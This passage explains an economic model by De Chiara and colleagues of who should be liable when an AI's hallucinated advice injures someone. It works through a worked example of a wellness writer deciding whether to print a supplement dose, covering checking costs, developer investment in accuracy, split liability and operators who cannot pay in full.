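In the model, an operator chooses between a safe action and a risky one that earns more but sometimes injures an outsider. For the writer, the safe action is leaving the dose out and the risky one is printing it. She can ask an AI whether the risky action is safe. A reliable answer is always correct and a hallucinated one is correct half the time, by chance, so an AI that is reliable in 80% of cases is right in 90%. She can pay to check an answer, which catches some hallucinations but not all. Injuring someone also damages her reputation. The developer can spend money to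 make the AI more accurate, but customers can't see how much it has spent.

If the operator has to pay for injuries, she makes the right decisions about checking and publishing, because she bears the whole cost of a mistake. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because it doesn't pay for injuries and can't charge more for accuracy that nobody can observe. If the developer has to pay, it invests in accuracy, but an operator who doesn't worry much about her reputation acts on the AI's answer without checking.

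One of the paper's numerical examples, scaled up so that the harm is $100,000, illustrates this. Printing the dose is worth $20,000 to the writer, there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous, and injuring a reader would cost her another $20,000 in reputation. A check costs $1,000 and catches 80% of hallucinations. By the paper's formulas, a liable writer leaves the dose out if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, prints it after a check if the AI is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and prints it unchecked above that. If the developer is liable instead, the writer never checks, because her expected loss of reputation ($6,000) is much smaller than the $20,000 she gains.

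De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the operator liable can be better only when it leads to checking that is worth the cost. Once the AI is accurate enough, the developer should pay. In the scaled example, developer liability becomes the better rule when the AI is right about 83% of the time before the developer improves it further. The best rule could therefore change as models improve.

When operators get better at catching errors, a liable developer may also respond by allowing more of them.

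The researchers also consider making the operator liable if she didn't check the advice and the developer liable if she did. This gives her a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong, since she may make a token check just to shift the loss to the developer. A court would also need good evidence of what she did, such as a note from a pharmacist rather than her own word that she had looked up the dose.

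Dividing the loss between the writer and the developer, as juries do with percentages, is a compromise, because a larger share for the writer makes her check more carefully but leads the developer to invest less in preventing errors.

Much of this depends on the assumption that customers can't see how accurate an AI is, which is only partly true. Developers have improved their models enormously without paying for many injuries, because customers compare products and competitors publish test results. The researchers accept that if everyone could see the accuracy, making the operator liable would be the best rule. But a writer can learn far more about a chatbot's general ability than about how often it gets supplement doses wrong. Checking is also easier for her than for a surgeon or an architect, because she can look up a dose in a few minutes, and that is a reason to keep her liable.

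The model also assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full, but the wellness writer can't. If the most she can lose is $5,000 plus her reputation, she has no reason to check on the same figures, and she prints the dose even if a check would have shown that it was hallucinated. Several liability makes this worse, because the $55,000 she can't pay falls on the reader, who couldn't have prevented the mistake. Neither she nor the companies have any reason to take that part of the loss into account.

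De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who studied injuries that people cause to others with a manufacturer's product. Hay and Spier found that making users liable is enough if they can pay and can judge how safe the product is. If users can't pay, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Under that rule, the writer of the supplement article would still lose her $5,000, the companies would pay the other $85,000, and the reader would bear only the $10,000 for his own carelessness.
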